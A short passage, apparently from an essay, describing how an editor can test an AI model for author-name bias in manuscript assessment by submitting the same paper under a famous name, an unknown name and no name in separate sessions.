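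An editor who uses a model to assess manuscripts can check for this bias by submitting the same manuscript in separate sessions under a famous name, an unknown name and no name, then comparing the results. She couldn't do this with a human reviewer, who would remember the paper from the first reading.
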